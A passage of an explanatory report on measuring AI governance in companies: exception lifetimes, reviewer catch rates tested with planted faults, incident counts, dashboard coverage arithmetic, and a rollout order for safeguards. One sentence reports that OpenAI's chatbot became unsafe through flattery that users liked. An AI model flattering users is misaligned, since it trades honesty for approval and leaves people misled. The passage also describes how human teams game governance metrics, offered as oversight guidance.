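A company needs to know how long its exceptions last as well as how many it grants. The average number open equals the number granted each month multiplied by the average number of months they last. If reviewers grant ten a month and each lasts six months, 60 are open at any time. At the same rate, 240 are open if each lasts two years.

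Teams can make exceptions look newer by closing them and opening new ones for the same gap. They can also put 20 features under one exception, or mark a requirement as "not applicable" so that they need no exception. The governance team can counter this by dating each gap from its first exception, counting the features covered instead of the exceptions, and checking a random sample of the "not applicable" answers.

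A company can test whether reviewers notice problems by planting faults, like those in the test shop BuggyCart. It could submit an agent with too much access, or a risk assessment that omits an obvious harm. The project could stay in a test environment so that a missed fault can't reach users. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted faults, the catch rate is 60 per cent, but with so few faults the true rate could plausibly be from 36 to 81 per cent. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to 50 to 70 per cent.

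The result also depends on who chooses the faults, because a governance team that wants a good score can plant easy ones. Reviewers may warn each other about the fake projects or learn to recognise them. It helps to copy faults from real incidents, vary them and let someone outside the governance team choose them. Even then, the catch rate applies only to the kinds of problem that someone thought to plant.

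Harm after release is the measure closest to what the company cares about, but it is hard to count. Microsoft's security response centre received more than 11,000 reports in 2025, and just over 600 of them became full AI safety or security cases. In its breakdown of cases, Microsoft classed 28 per cent as "not a vulnerability". A rise in reports could therefore mean more harm, more users or an easier reporting form. Rare disasters are even harder to track, because a product with a 10 per cent chance of a serious incident each year will, on average, have none in nine years out of ten.

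A product team could lower its incident count by hiding the reporting button or classing more reports as out of scope. To guard against this, someone outside the team can re-examine a sample of the dismissed reports. The company can also review a random sample of conversations, including those nobody complained about. This is necessary because users may not report unsafe behaviour they like, and many liked the flattery that made OpenAI's chatbot unsafe.

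### A dashboard at 95 per cent

The invented company has an estimated 400 AI features, of which 240 are on the register. Every feature needs an assessment of likely harm, and teams have completed 228. Tests with planted faults suggest that an assessment catches 60 per cent of a feature's problems.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Completion rate on the dashboard | 228 ÷ 240 | 95% |
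| Coverage | 228 ÷ 400 | 57% |
| Share of all problems caught | 0.57 × 0.60 | 34% |

All three figures are correct, but a director who sees only the first will think the work is almost done. The 57 per cent is also a generous measure of coverage, because it includes every completed assessment, whether or not it works.

The figure of 34 per cent depends on problems being spread evenly across features. If unregistered features have twice as many problems each, the assessments catch only 24 per cent. If registered features have twice as many each, because teams registered their riskiest ones, the figure rises to 43 per cent. The estimate of 60 per cent is also uncertain. If it came from only 20 planted faults, the share of all problems caught could be from about 21 to 46 per cent, even with problems spread evenly.

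The example also shows where more effort would help.

| Change | Dashboard | Problems caught |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the 12 missing assessments | 100% | 36% |
| Improve assessments so that they catch 90% | 95% | 51% |
| Register all 400 features and assess 95% of them | 95% | 57% |
| Do both of the last two | 95% | 86% |

Chasing the last 12 assessments would produce a perfect score on the dashboard but add almost no protection. The two most useful changes would leave that score unchanged. Registering every feature would give reviewers 380 assessments to read instead of 228. If they rushed and caught only 45 per cent of the problems in the assessments they read, the company would catch 43 per cent overall, which is still better than 34 per cent but loses much of the gain. Catching a problem protects users only if the company then fixes it.

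### A rollout order for a company with many teams

A company can't introduce everything at once, and the order matters because some steps make later ones easier. The order below is an inference, since nobody has tested the whole sequence. The evidence for individual steps comes mostly from ordinary software.

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| 1. List AI features from bills, traffic and code as well as the register | Inference, though Grab's gateway shows that a company can collect the traffic data |
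| 2. Review the few features that could cause severe, irreversible harm | Inference, in line with practice at Microsoft and Grab |
| 3. Send model calls through a shared gateway that logs them | Evidence that a large company can do it, but inference that it reduces harm |
| 4. Start agents with no access and enforce limits outside the model | Evidence from one small experiment, in which a simple filter blocked every forbidden request |
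| 5. Make safeguards compulsory for new features, and give old ones exceptions with end dates | Evidence from Google's web code that the approach works, but inference for AI |
| 6. Put each remaining requirement in the team's task and test it at release | Evidence from experiments on passwords and code review, and from Facebook's warnings |
| 7. Plant faults, repeat a sample of reviews and report coverage | Evidence that planted faults expose weak checks, but inference that reviewers then improve |

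The inventory comes first because the company needs it to find the riskiest features and to measure everything else. The urgent reviews come next, since the company shouldn't wait a year for a gateway before checking an agent that can move money. The shared tools then come before the demands on individual teams, so that teams have an easy way to add each safeguard before anyone penalises them for lacking it. The end dates in step 5 are essential because missing safeguards, unlike memory flaws, don't become rarer with age.

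A decentralised group can start with the systems its divisions share. At the multinational that Jafari Meimandi and colleagues studied, the group had helped develop more than half of the AI systems its business units used. A safeguard built into those systems would reach many units without separate negotiations. For other systems, the researchers propose common minimum standards, a central source of advice, and local decisions about how to meet the standards. The proposal fits what they observed, but they did not test whether it makes adoption more even.

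Step 6 will go more smoothly if governance work uses the routines teams already have. At the start-up where Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos ran their workshop, the governance officer scheduled it during a strategy meeting that was already bringing remote developers to the office. He then turned the resulting actions into tickets in the company's usual project tracker, spread over 12 months. The team also found that its product already complied with the rule about telling users they are dealing with an AI, and only needed documentation. A large company could avoid many arguments by checking for existing compliance before it assigns new work.

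The company can also use the rollout to replace some of the inferences with evidence. Suppose 60 teams with similar products are waiting for the shared filter, and the platform staff can connect only 30 of them this quarter. If the company chooses the first 30 at random, it can send the same test requests to all 60 products and compare the two groups' results and users' reports of harm. Half of the teams would have had to wait anyway, so the comparison takes little work beyond the testing. The company should leave teams with high-risk products out of the random selection and connect them immediately.
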